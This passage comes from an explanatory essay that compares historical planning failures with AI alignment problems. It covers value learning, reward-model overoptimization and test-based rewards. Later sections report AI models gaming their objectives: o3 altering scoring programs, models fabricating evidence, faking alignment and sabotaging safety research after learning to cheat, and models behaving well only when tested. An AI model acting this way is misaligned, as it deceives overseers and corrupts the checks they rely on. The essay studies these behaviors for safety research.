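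The 1958 harvest supports each of them on one point. Tan knew that the reports were exaggerated and reduced them, but his worst case was still almost twice the real harvest. He would have been nearly right if he had ignored the reports and repeated the 1957 figure. But more checking did help once it relied on different sources. Liu learned in only two months in Hunan what years of official reports had concealed.

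### Who notices, who reports and who can reverse

Peasants in China noticed the error first because it was killing them. They hid grain, ate green crops from the fields and tried to leave, and their deaths eventually became impossible to conceal. A mistake in an AI's objective may produce no such signs at first. Raters may know too little to recognize a bad answer, and some harms appear slowly. Wentworth gives the example of leaded petrol, whose effects became clear only after decades of use on a huge scale.

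The people who could have reported the famine risked their careers or worse. AI companies work among customers, competitors, outside researchers and journalists who can publish what they find. China had no comparable scrutiny in 1959, and arguably met all four of Scott's conditions for disaster. This difference weakens the comparison, but it depends on the society around the AI rather than the AI itself, and it would shrink if companies kept their most capable systems to themselves. Developers also rely partly on a model's own account of what it is doing, and training on human approval could make that account as unreliable as the grain reports.

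Developers' greatest advantage over the Chinese government is speed. The government had one harvest a year to learn from and took more than two years to send relief, while developers can test a model in hours. They can also copy the model, run it through thousands of situations, change one detail at a time and retrain it, which the government could not do with provincial officials.

But a test is useful only if the model behaves the same way outside it. Leaders who toured the countryside during the famine learned little, because local officials knew they were coming. A model that can tell a test from real use might behave well only when tested. Harms suggests isolating copies of the model and trying to make them believe that nobody is watching. He accepts that developers can't do this perfectly and that it could make the model suspicious, but thinks the results would still count as evidence.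 They would, but a good result would be least informative about the most capable models, because they are the most likely to realize they are being watched.

In China, only Mao could reverse the policy, and for a long time nobody could make him. Developers can go back to an earlier version of a model or halt its training, as AI companies did in 2026. They can't recall a model that other people have already downloaded, or correct an AI that is able to stop them. Such an AI might also lack the incentive that An and colleagues gave their planner, who fed the peasants because he needed their work. If machines could do that work, an AI whose only objective was industrial output would have no reason to end a famine, even if its information were accurate.

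### A record that contains only recoveries

Humanity has recovered from every planning failure so far, including this one, but nobody would be alive to study the record if it hadn't. If ten past disasters had each carried a 10 percent chance of ending humanity, the chance of surviving all ten would have been about 35 percent. Any surviving historians would count ten recoveries, the same number they would count if the disasters had carried no such risk. Counting recoveries therefore can't show that the next failure will be reversible.

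The limits on states are a better reason to think that past plans never came close to ending humanity, but they give no reason to think that a system without those limits would be safe.

Yudkowsky claims in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that people are not on course to solve alignment by the "first critical try". He does not claim that it would be impossible with a hundred years and unlimited retries, which is how science usually proceeds. A commenter in a related discussion accepted that there may be only one such try but denied that people can learn nothing from earlier failures. Another commenter, replying to Wentworth, thought that the real problem was an irreversible catastrophe, whether AI develops quickly or slowly. The important question is then how many attempts developers get before they make a mistake they can't undo. The Chinese government got as many attempts as it needed, though its failures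 killed a terrible number of people.

Kovarik (2024) raises the possibility that current scientific methods can't detect the dynamics that would lead to extinction from AI, whether or not the risk is real. If that is right, the lack of an irreversible failure in the historical record is evidence of neither safety nor danger. Estimates of how likely people are to permanently lose control of an AI have to come from studying AI systems and the institutions that oversee them.

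## Face generators and language models: values learned from human data

The Soviet planners and the owner of the Outcome Pump had to spell out what they wanted, and they left things out. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, mostly don't try to list what they want. They train a network on a vast amount of text that people wrote for other reasons, and then on people's judgements of its answers. If planning failed because the planners' lists were too short, we may learn little from it about systems that are trained without such a list.

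### How a language model learns what people value

Developers usually train a language model in stages:

1. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next word, or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the network slightly to make the correct continuation more likely.
2. People write examples of good answers, and developers train the model to produce answers like them.
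3. People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. Developers train a reward model to predict these choices, then adjust the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly.
4. Some developers also write down principles. The model uses them to criticize and revise its own answers, or to judge which of two answers is better, and developers train it on the results.

Developers now also reward models for completing tasks that a computer can check, such as programming problems.

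Pretraining teaches a model a great deal about values without anyone listing them. Knowing what people apologize for, for example, helps it predict the end of a sentence about an apology. Even boredom, the value that Yudkowsky imagined a designer leaving out, appears throughout the training text, because people often complain about repetition. But the text also contains propaganda and swindlers' letters, and a model fresh from pretraining will continue a swindler's letter as readily as a kind one. Later training stages, which use far less data, are supposed to make the model act on what it has learned about what people value, and not on what it has learned about what they despise.

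### The missing nose

Grace thinks the usual examples of fragile value describe the wrong kind of mistake. They remove one component of value entirely, such as boredom, and show that the result is terrible. Human faces are fragile by that standard too, since a face without a nose doesn't look like a face. But programs that learn faces from photographs don't leave out the nose. Almost none of the faces she saw on a website of computer-generated portraits were obviously misshapen, although one was made of neon green goo.

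A person writing down human values from memory might leave out boredom, much as a child drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose. Grace guesses that writing values down seemed closer to the plan for AI in 2009, when *Value is Fragile* appeared, and that people remembered its conclusion without revising it for machines that learn from examples. These machines make smaller errors, which *Value is Fragile* says little about.

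She also finds it hard to describe values that are close enough to human values to come out of extensive training but would still be disastrous. Perhaps the AI has a slightly different concept of justice, or cares a little more about satisfaction than joy. Or perhaps it concludes from people's inaction that they want everything to stay as it is, and crushes any attempt at improvement. People already disagree about values, and one person might reach different conclusions after different periods of reflection. An AI whose values fell within that range would be no worse, on average, than other people deciding the future.

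Grace's argument assumes that training produces a system with values close to the intended ones. She acknowledges that it might instead produce a system that understands its situation and pretends to have those values until it is free to act on its own. Its real values could be almost anything, and more examples of human judgement would not necessarily bring them closer to the intended ones.

Small errors can also cause harm. The restaurant agent described earlier had an objective that left nothing out, and it did damage only because the weights were wrong. In Grace's terms, the objective had a nose of slightly the wrong size, and the harm came from how the agent acted on that error.

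### Sampling a face and maximizing a score

Nate Soares, of Yudkowsky's institute MIRI, gave the best-known reply to the face argument. He wanted to see whether the image a network scores as most face-like would still look human. He expected it wouldn't, even if the same kind of technology could produce thousands of convincing portraits.

The portraits on Grace's website come from a generative adversarial network, which has two parts. The generator turns random numbers into images, while the discriminator tries to tell those images from real photographs, and each improves by competing with the other. After training, people use only the generator, feeding it new random numbers to get a sample from the range of faces it has learned. Soares instead had in mind taking a network that scores images and searching for the image with the highest score. Early searches of this kind using image classifiers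 produced nightmarish pictures full of eyes and fur.

A defender of Grace's analogy pointed out that one can also get the generator's most typical face by setting all its random inputs to zero, and that this face is perfectly normal. This is true, but it doesn't show what a search for the highest-scoring image would find. A network's rare mistakes seldom turn up in random samples, but a search for the highest score will find one if it happens to score well.

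The formula for optimization strength given earlier shows how one operation turns into the other. Let *p*(*x*) be the chance that the generator draws an image *x*, let *s*(*x*) be the image's score, and choose each image with a probability proportional to

*p*(*x*) e^(*k*·*s*(*x*)).

Suppose the generator produces a convincing face 90 percent of the time, a botched one nearly 10 percent, and a meaningless pattern once in a billion images. The scorer gives convincing faces a 9 and botched ones a 5, but mistakenly gives the pattern a 10.

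| Optimization strength *k* | Chance of a convincing face | Chance of the meaningless pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | one in a billion |
| 1 | 99.8% | about three in a billion |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 0.002% |
| 20 | 65% | 35% |
| 30 | under 0.01% | over 99.9% |

At first, giving weight to the score improves the images by removing the botched faces. Because the generator models ordinary faces, the pattern doesn't appear until *k* is large enough to overcome odds of a billion to one. The numbers are invented, but image generators that combine a model of realistic pictures with a scorer work roughly this way, as does language model training that penalizes a model for moving far from its earlier behavior.

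The dispute is then about which operation a powerful AI will resemble. Grace's defenders said that people generally don't search for the most face-like image unless they want something horrifying, and that a planning system could also use a score to steer a learned model of realistic plans. Their opponents replied that someone who wants a superb essay has no use for a typical one. They argued that a system that stays close to what people have already done can't do much better than people, and that a very good future might look strange to anyone alive now, so there will be pressure to turn up *k*.

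A plan can also be realistic and bad. One of Grace's defenders thought this was the real danger. He compared it to asking for a picture of a happy person and getting a convincing picture of a corpse, because the scorer was too weak to tell the difference. He proposed improving the scorer along with the generator. But judging a plan takes more than recognizing a face. During China's famine, local officials staged what visiting leaders saw, and a person judging an AI's plans could similarly approve one that only looked successful.

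Grace seems right that learning from examples greatly reduces the risk of leaving out something as obvious as a nose. Soares's reply identifies a different risk, which depends on how strongly a system pursues a learned score and how the score behaves far from the examples. If future systems mostly sample, or select only mildly for high scores, the face analogy is a good reason for optimism.

### A usable function

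In 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett made a related argument about GPT-4, OpenAI's language model. He thought it had gone a long way towards providing the usable function that value identification requires. GPT-4 generally gave reasonable answers to ethical questions, and it did what users meant rather than what they literally said. Barnett thought it was approaching the reliability of an average person. He expected that developers would soon be able to ask a similar model whether an outcome was good or bad and use its answers as an adequate value function.

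Barnett also thought MIRI's researchers should become more optimistic, because they had described this problem as hard. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares called this a fairly realistic depiction of AI. He said the first difficulty was that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. Barnett did not expect near-future AI systems to fail badly at such a task.

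Much of the argument that followed turned on three things that are easy to confuse:

- A system *understands* human values if it can predict what people would approve of.
- It supplies a *usable function* if people can ask it about an outcome and rely on the answer.
- It *cares* about human values if they govern what it does, including when nobody asks.

The Soviet nail manager understood what builders needed, but the ministry could not use his understanding because he had reasons to lie. He also didn't care enough to make the right nails. Barnett's claim concerned whether people could use GPT-4's understanding of human values. He explicitly denied that MIRI had expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people, and he did not claim that GPT-4 cared about them.

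Yudkowsky replied, as he later did in his note on the Outcome Pump, that prediction was never the hard part. In his view, the complexity of value matters at a later step, when values have to be put into an AI's preferences. Putting anything there is difficult and unreliable, and complicated values make it more dangerous because there is more to get wrong. A model that can predict what people say about morality won't necessarily act on it.

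A commenter suggested that language models might make the message short again, because if a model already contains a good account of human values, the instruction could be to ask it what is good. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, replied that an instruction to dial a random phone number and ask whoever picks up is just as short, and nobody thinks that it solves part of the alignment problem. He argued that GPT-4 would justify much more optimism only if someone showed how to use it.

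The telephone is a poor analogy in one way. A stranger on the phone lacks the context of each decision and could never keep up with a fast machine, while a language model can read a long description and answer millions of questions. Text can also give people a readable record of a system's reasoning, an idea MIRI had shown interest in. But Bensinger was right that access to a good adviser doesn't make anyone follow the advice. A machine built to maximize the adviser's approval would take the advice too literally, and its objective would favor searching for the outcomes that the adviser wrongly rates highest.

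It is harder to say whether a language model cares about anything. Some participants asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 merely predicted human preferences and did not have them. Developers can change a model's behavior by training, and if its behavior is not evidence about its motives, it is unclear what would be. Vojta Kovarik was willing to say that current models do care about people's preferences to some degree. He thought the important question was whether a powerful AI would care *robustly*, meaning that it would care about nothing else that conflicts with those preferences, apply them correctly in new situations, and keep doing so under much stronger optimization. He said he would become more optimistic if developers could, without adding separate filters, make models that users can't trick into breaking their rules.

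This framing seems better than asking whether a model "really" cares. The nail manager presumably cared about builders a little, and he might have made them decent nails in a quiet month with no bonus at stake.

### Ordinary judgements and idealized ones

The two sides also meant different things by "human values". Barnett meant the judgements people make when asked. Yudkowsky and Soares often meant what people would judge after learning more and reflecting for much longer. Yudkowsky calls an ideal of this kind "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be.

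The values people express in writing can differ greatly from the values a machine should preserve. A model trained only on what Europeans wrote in 1700 would probably have reported that slavery was acceptable. That might have accurately described most writers' opinions, but one would not want a powerful machine to make them permanent.

Soares argued that the hard part is identifying concepts worth optimizing for without limit. In his view, ordinary people can't do this directly, so a model that answers moral dilemmas as well as they do can't either. He thought the best solution was probably indirect, such as pointing the AI at the results of careful human deliberation. If the AI instead relied on a language model's imitation of that deliberation, subtle flaws in the model's philosophical reasoning could lead to large differences in the result. Soares added that he had generally used the fragility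 of value to show newcomers that there is a problem at all. He thought getting an AI to aim at any chosen target was much harder.

Barnett thought this standard was too high. MIRI's own writers had recommended building an AI for limited tasks before one that would run the world, and had described even the limited version as extremely difficult. An AI asked to cure cancer without harming patients doesn't need a complete theory of what is good. Ordinary judgement, applied consistently, would prevent nearly everything that could go wrong in the stories about wishes.

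On this point, Barnett's argument weakens the planning comparison more than it weakens Yudkowsky's position. The Soviet planners failed by the standards of an ordinary customer who needed a frying pan, not by the standard of what humanity would want after centuries of reflection. A language model can already apply the customer's standards, so the planning cases illustrate the part of the problem on which AI has made the most progress, and they offer almost no evidence about idealized values.

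Barnett asked for an example of moral reflection that people could do and models still couldn't do by 2028. Soares proposed a test in which a model learns only from data up to 1990 and must say what superintelligent machines should do. He didn't expect the upcoming multimodal models to come up with indirect proposals like coherent extrapolated volition on their own, though he admitted that the test was only loosely related to the ability he had in mind. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) later complained in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that people who predict catastrophe have no standard argument for critics to respond to.

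### How models judge and behave

Later research supports Barnett's claim about ordinary moral judgement, with some qualifications. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Dillion and colleagues asked Americans to compare advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o with that of The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column. Participants rated the model's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. These ratings measure how good the advice seems to readers, which training on human approval also tends to improve.

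*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found that, in moral dilemmas, the models tested preferred inaction to action more strongly than people did. Most also leaned towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice, even though the wording should not matter. The models considered the things that people consider but weighed them differently, which is unlike a face generator leaving out the nose. A user can tolerate errors this small, but it would be unwise to give the same function to a strong optimizer, which could exploit them by choosing the wording.

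A model's answers to set questions are weak evidence of how it behaves in use. *Values in the Wild* (2025), by Huang, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic, analysed about 300,000 real conversations with the company's Claude models and identified 3,307 distinct values in the replies, more than any quota covered. Many concerned being helpful, clear or thorough, while others appeared only in particular settings, such as healthy boundaries in relationship advice. A few conversations showed values such as dominance, probably because users had found ways around the model's training. However, another AI model classified the values, and a system that expresses a value in a reply may not act on it when working alone for hours towards a goal.

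Anthropic uses written principles in training Claude, but they differ from the planner's list because they generally rely on good judgement rather than fixed rules. They appear in a long new constitution, published in January 2026, which describes the character and conduct the company wants. The constitution keeps a few absolute prohibitions, for example on helping people make biological weapons. It also gives reasons for generally favouring judgement. For example, if developers train a model always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when this doesn't serve the person, the model might learn that it is the kind of system that protects itself first, and behave accordingly elsewhere.

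A Soviet ministry that added a cost target to a quantity target had to hope that managers would not exploit the conflict between them. A language model's constitution relies instead on the model having learned, from millions of examples, what people mean by a word such as "honest". The principles can select from that knowledge without replacing it. But a well-written constitution doesn't prove that training has made a model follow it. Under its constitution, Claude is meant to give a very high priority to not undermining human oversight, partly because training might have given it mistaken values without anyone noticing.

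### Whose judgements?

A learned objective reflects the judgements of particular people. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about forty contractors, who agreed with one another on roughly 73 percent of comparisons. If 70 of 100 people prefer one kind of answer and 30 prefer another, a model that maximizes the chance of approval will always give the majority's answer, rather than giving the minority's 30 percent of the time. The foresters' tables left out the villagers' fodder, whereas here the data can include the minority's preferences on every question and the model will still never follow them.

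*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 research papers on aligning AI with human values. Most did not define values and relied heavily on preferences as a substitute. Ahmed and colleagues think this risks reducing complex ideas that depend on culture to a choice between two options. They also warn that researchers are replacing human annotators with synthetic data and AI models that act as judges, which could close off ways for people to contest the values a model learns.

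They have identified a real simplification, but it differs from the planners'. It leaves out an annotator's reason for choosing and how strongly she and others disagree. The danger for a society is then that AI systems might serve some people's values quite well and ignore other people's. That would be unjust and perhaps very harmful, but it is different from a future with no value for anyone.

### Will later systems still resemble people?

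All of this evidence comes from systems that learned mainly by imitating people. Steven Byrnes (2026) argues in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* that this evidence is a poor guide to artificial superintelligence (ASI). By "ruthless" he means willing to lie, cheat and steal whenever that brings an advantage, with no concern for who lives or dies. He agrees that today's language models are not like that.

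Byrnes starts from the fact that an AI can't accomplish anything impressive by acting at random, so something must explain how it finds the right actions. He thinks only two explanations work in practice. One is imitation, in which the AI does what a skilled person would do. The other is consequentialism, in which it has desires about what happens and searches for actions that fulfil them. He thinks language models owe their abilities almost entirely to imitation in pretraining, and are decent because the people they imitate mostly are. In his view, consequentialist systems are ruthless unless someone prevents it, and they turn "it is bad to lie" into "it is bad to get caught lying".

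Byrnes then describes two possible futures. If language models keep relying on imitation, he thinks they will never go far beyond what people already know, and developers will reach superintelligence with another kind of AI that doesn't rely on it. If developers do take language models that far, he thinks they will have done it by adding consequentialism. He concludes that the source of today's good behavior is gone in either case. He expects the first future, but his conclusion applies to both.

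To explain why imitation would fade, he imagines millions of language models sealed in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years, and asks whether they could invent entire new sciences, as humanity did without outside instruction. They would need a test of what works to decide which new ideas to keep, or their errors would accumulate. As the models retrained themselves on whatever passed the test, the influence of the original human text would shrink towards zero.

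Several readers thought *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* drew too sharp a line between imitation and consequentialism. People pursue goals, and they invented writing and mathematics, but most are not ruthless. They also notice when success at a smaller goal starts to conflict with what they care about, and change course. A model that imitates people might learn this restraint along with their way of pursuing goals. One commenter thought it more than 50 percent likely that training a good character early, and reinforcing it throughout, would produce AI systems that were both capable and nice, though he was less sure about superintelligence.

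In reply, Byrnes questioned how written constitutions work. A model that has read "I will be honest" tends to continue honestly because in human writing those words usually come before honest ones. If everyone who promised honesty in print then lied, the same training would produce a model that lies. The method therefore relies on the model staying fairly close to its pretraining, and it should become less effective as the model changes. Developers could instead use a fixed AI judge to correct the model, but under strong training the model would learn to fool the judge, and under weak training it would eventually drift too far for the judge to correct.

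This is a serious argument, but nobody has built the system it describes. Byrnes doubts that a language model could ever learn in this way, and his critics couldn't say exactly how one would, so neither side could test much. One of his premises is easier to check. A commenter observed that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of language model training. If models trained heavily with reinforcement learning remain about as decent as before, consequentialist training does less harm to their values than he supposes. If they become more willing to cheat as their training rewards results, he has evidence for his view well before superintelligence arrives. In his June 2026 post *Sympathy for both sides of the egregious misalignment debate*, he still held that careful thought about superintelligence gives good reasons to expect ruthlessness, unless someone invents new alignment techniques.

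### What a learned value function would have changed

If the Soviet ministry had owned a modern language model, it could have asked the model about any proposed shipment, and the long struggle to patch the indicators would have been largely unnecessary. A model can learn complex values from human data without anyone having to write them down. This removes the most popular lesson of the planning stories, that people will leave something essential out of an objective because they can't list everything they want.

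But once the ministry paid bonuses for shipments the model approved, managers would have looked for bad shipments that it approved by mistake. They would have found fewer bad shipments that earned a bonus than under a quota in tonnes, and perhaps none worth the trouble. A much stronger optimizer might find many. Experiments can measure how quickly a learned score becomes unreliable under that kind of pressure.

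The model would have changed little for the Prussian crown, which wanted revenue. In China, planners didn't know how much grain there was, and a model trained on the official reports of 1958 would have reproduced their inflated harvest figures.

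## Reward models and coding tests: learned objectives and explicit indicators

In 2022, reward models were the main way of turning human judgements into a training objective. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the standard experiment on these learned scores. It found that a learned score is rather like a planner's indicator, in that pursuing it helps at first and later does harm. Since then, developers have also gone back to explicit indicators, such as tests that a program must pass, and models have learned to pass them without solving the intended problem.

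### Optimizing against a learned score

Checking whether optimization improves a model's answers would require people to judge a very large number of them, which is expensive. Gao and colleagues instead used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and they used most of these labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized against a proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

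They optimized in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, a language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the language model itself changes, so that answers with high proxy scores become more common. Either way, the answers drift away from those the original model would have given. Gao and colleagues measured this drift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For best-of-*n* it is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score *R* closely followed these curves:

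- best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(*α* − *β*·*d*)
- reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(*α* − *β*·log *d*)

Here *α* determines how much optimization helps at first, and *β* determines how soon it starts to do harm. The original model's average answer scores 0, and one unit is one standard deviation of the gold scores.

The table shows best-of-*n* curves for two hypothetical reward models. Both have *α* = 0.8, and *β* is 0.2 for one and 0.1 for the other.

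| Number of answers to choose from | *d* | Gold score, *β* = 0.2 | Gold score, *β* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| 150 | 2.0 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| 60,000 | 3.2 | 0.53 | 1.53 |
| 24 million | 4.0 | 0 | 1.60 |
| 1 billion | 4.4 | −0.39 | 1.58 |

Halving *β* doubles the best achievable score and moves the peak from about 150 answers to about 24 million. In the experiments, *β* fell smoothly as the reward models grew, so a larger reward model could be optimized much further before the score peaked. More data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

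Both curves fall without limit as *d* grows, but the unlimited loss that seems to support the fragility argument lies well beyond the range anyone has data for. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. In the worked example with the weaker reward model, choosing among 60,000 answers is worse than choosing among 150, but still much better than not choosing at all.

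Gao and colleagues also optimized two language models, with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, against the same proxy. This is like giving two managers of different ability the same quota, a comparison the nail story lacks. The larger model gave better answers to begin with and gained less from optimization. Its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller model's, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same size, so the more capable model did not exploit the proxy more. However, the experiment compared only two sizes, and Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might not hold for models capable of deliberately manipulating a proxy.

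The gold model was itself only a stand-in for human judgment. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the proxy scored "A sponge" highest among ten answers. Among 100, its top-scoring answer was about a tornado and had a much lower gold score. Among 30,000, its top-scoring answer was about a pothole, and the gold model scored that answer slightly above the sponge, which a person would not have done. Scores for a single question are noisy, but the example shows that these curves measure only the gap between the proxy and the gold model. The gap between the gold model and people could add to the damage.

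### What later studies changed

Some newer training methods skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly on people's comparisons, but this does not avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits these methods when GPT-4's judgement of the answers replaces the gold score.

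Gao and colleagues had found no simple rule for the effect of data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They had each proxy choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions. The best achievable gold score grew roughly as √(log *M*), where *M* is the number of comparisons. This held even when they added enough noise to change about a third of the labels.

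Such growth is very slow. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the data by 500 but raises √(log *M*) by only about 40 percent. According to their theory, developers should also let the KL divergence grow only about as fast as log *M*. If they optimize less, they miss improvements the data would support, and if they optimize more, they risk exploiting the proxy's errors.

On this evidence, a learned objective is a much better indicator than tonnes of nails, but it is still useful only within a limited range, which developers can extend with more resources. They can also replace the reward model during training. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing a reinforcement learning run into *k* stages and training a new reward model for each raises the final gold score by *β*·*d*·log *k*. Soviet planners who revised their indicators every year were doing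 something similar, with far less information about what had gone wrong.

None of these experiments could have produced a catastrophe, because the models only answered questions. Aouad and colleagues also assume in their theory that true answer quality follows a normal distribution, which lacks the heavy tails that make strong selection dangerous.

### Tests as rewards

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a computer program takes the place of the reward model. It compares a mathematical answer with the known solution, or runs a piece of code to see whether it passes a set of tests. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) credits this method with improving models' reasoning in mathematics and coding. A common version works as follows:

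1. The model writes several answers to the same problem.
2. The program gives each answer 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.
3. Training makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely, and the others less likely.
4. The cycle repeats with other problems.

If one answer out of eight passes, the average score is 1/8, so training pushes the model strongly towards whatever that answer did, whether it solved the problem or exploited a flaw in the tests. Once all eight answers pass, none is above average and the model stops learning from that problem.

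"Tests passed" is an indicator, like tonnes of nails. A program can pass every test and still fail on inputs the tests leave out. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* explains that when a model produces more incorrect answers that pass, its average reward can rise while its real performance falls.

Researchers usually have to infer this from separate checks, because they don't know the true reward for each answer. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) avoids this difficulty by using tasks whose rules a computer can apply exactly, both to the result and to how the model reached it. It then replaced the exact checker with faulty ones. Models trained on one checker that accepted too much earned less true reward than models trained on the exact checker in every replication run, and the loss was statistically significant in most runs. A second checker that accepted too much caused an even larger loss.

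A model in training can attempt a coding test far more often than a Soviet factory manager could try new ways to meet a quota. If an exploit turns up by chance once in 10,000 attempts, a manager who tried one new trick a month would need more than 800 years to expect to find it. A training run with a million attempts would produce it about a hundred times and reward it each time.

The checking is also automatic. Nobody can bribe the program that runs the tests, but it will miss an obviously useless result, like the giant nail, unless somebody wrote a test for it. Tests are easy to revise, which partly makes up for this. Developers can correct one the same day and restore a copy of the model from before it learned the exploit. The ministry could change a quota, but a manager would still remember how he had beaten the last one.

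Using tests also makes a learned system more like the ones that worry writers on AI alignment. Tests check only outcomes, and as Marklund and colleagues point out, an objective based on outcomes lets a designer reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one. Designers use tests because they don't have to specify the method, but this also leaves room for methods that nobody wanted.

### Models that know they are cheating

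Unlike the boat that circled for points in OpenAI's racing game, today's models have a concept of what a race is. They sometimes cheat anyway, and METR, an organization that tests what AI systems can do, reported many cases in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). The report deals mainly with o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released that year. In some runs o3 altered the scoring program, and in others it got hold of the answer that the program compared with o3's output.

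METR asked o3 ten times whether one such plan followed the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. On other tasks it reliably answered that its exploit was what the user wanted, so it did not always identify its exploits as cheating.

The nail manager also knew that his nails were useless, but he made them to earn a bonus. METR points out that models receive no reward for their scores on its evaluations, so o3's cheating there is like a manager making tiny nails after the ministry has abolished the bonus. o3 probably earned rewards by cheating during training and kept cheating on tasks that looked similar.

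The chess experiments described earlier left open whether clearer instructions would have been enough. METR tested different wordings on one task, with 20 runs for each. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, or not to cheat, made almost no difference, and the model still planned to cheat in most runs. When the prompt said the work would help scientists and have real consequences, o3 planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs, though METR thinks the model could probably tell the story was contrived.

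Instructions work better in some other settings. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, found that explicitly forbidding an exploit substantially reduced it, as did letting a model give up on a task it couldn't complete, but neither eliminated it. They used eight settings, most of them unrelated to code, and every leading model they tested cheated at least sometimes in most of the settings. One setting resembles a situation Soviet managers faced. A model has to record confirmed sales on the last day of the quarter, but the valid ones fall short of its quota. Its emails mention other sales that it could record improperly, such as a colleague's.

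They also compared four pairs of openly available models, each a model before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The later model cheated more often in every pair, by 32 to 170 percent. The increase averaged 301 percent in coding settings and 43 percent elsewhere, which fits the idea that models learn to cheat from coding tests. Part of the increase probably comes from greater ability, because some earlier models could not make enough progress on the harder tasks to cheat.

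People seem to cheat less than models in the same position. METR pays people to attempt its tasks, and pays more for better scores, but knows of only one person who used an exploit like the models'. Some could cheat more easily, for example by starting the clock late, and a few did. The Soviet record shows that people will game an indicator when their careers depend on it and nobody who matters will object. METR's testers had much less at stake, so the comparison doesn't show that human values would prevent cheating under pressure.

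### When cheating spoils the measurement

By June 2026, cheating had made one of the field's best-known measurements very hard to interpret. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software, and its time horizon estimate for the model depended on how it scored the runs with cheating.

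| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the runs in which the model cheated removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. Counting those runs as failures may understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to do the tasks honestly. METR had to rely on other benchmark scores and the general trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

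The planners in Beijing had a similar problem with the harvest of 1958, since officials had learned to inflate the number the planners needed for their decisions. But a gamed indicator does much less damage when somebody can still see how the number was produced. METR could examine what the model had done in each run, so it knew which results to distrust and could publish three estimates with their uncertainty, whereas Tan Zhenlin could only guess how much to discount the reported harvest.

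### When cheating spreads to other behavior

Nothing in the nail factory story suggests that a manager who learned to make tiny nails would then misbehave in other ways, but language models that learn to cheat can. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes an experiment that Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published in November 2025 as *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They used reinforcement learning to train models on coding tasks with exploitable tests. Models that learned to cheat on the tests also reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious users, pretended to be aligned and sabotaged safety research, even though their training had not directly rewarded any of these behaviors.

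Researchers call this emergent misalignment, meaning that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. In the fragility argument, a powerful optimizer does harm because harm raises its score. Framing a colleague does not help a program pass its tests, so this is a different danger.

Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect with an openly available model, Llama-3.3-70B. They gave it 103 coding problems whose tests contained errors, so that a correct program would fail, and hinted at ways of cheating. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time. They then tested the models in unrelated scenarios. In one, a model working for a trading firm learns that the firm will give it a larger role if one more human manager breaks the rules, and it can fabricate the evidence. Models that had learned to cheat scored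 clearly worse for misconduct than those that had not.

MacDiarmid and colleagues had found that the most reliable remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this case, which is called inoculation prompting. The model still learns to cheat on the tests, but the bad behavior mostly doesn't spread. Jose and Stastny's models also cheated as before with such a prompt, but scored about as well in the unrelated scenarios as models that had never learned to cheat.

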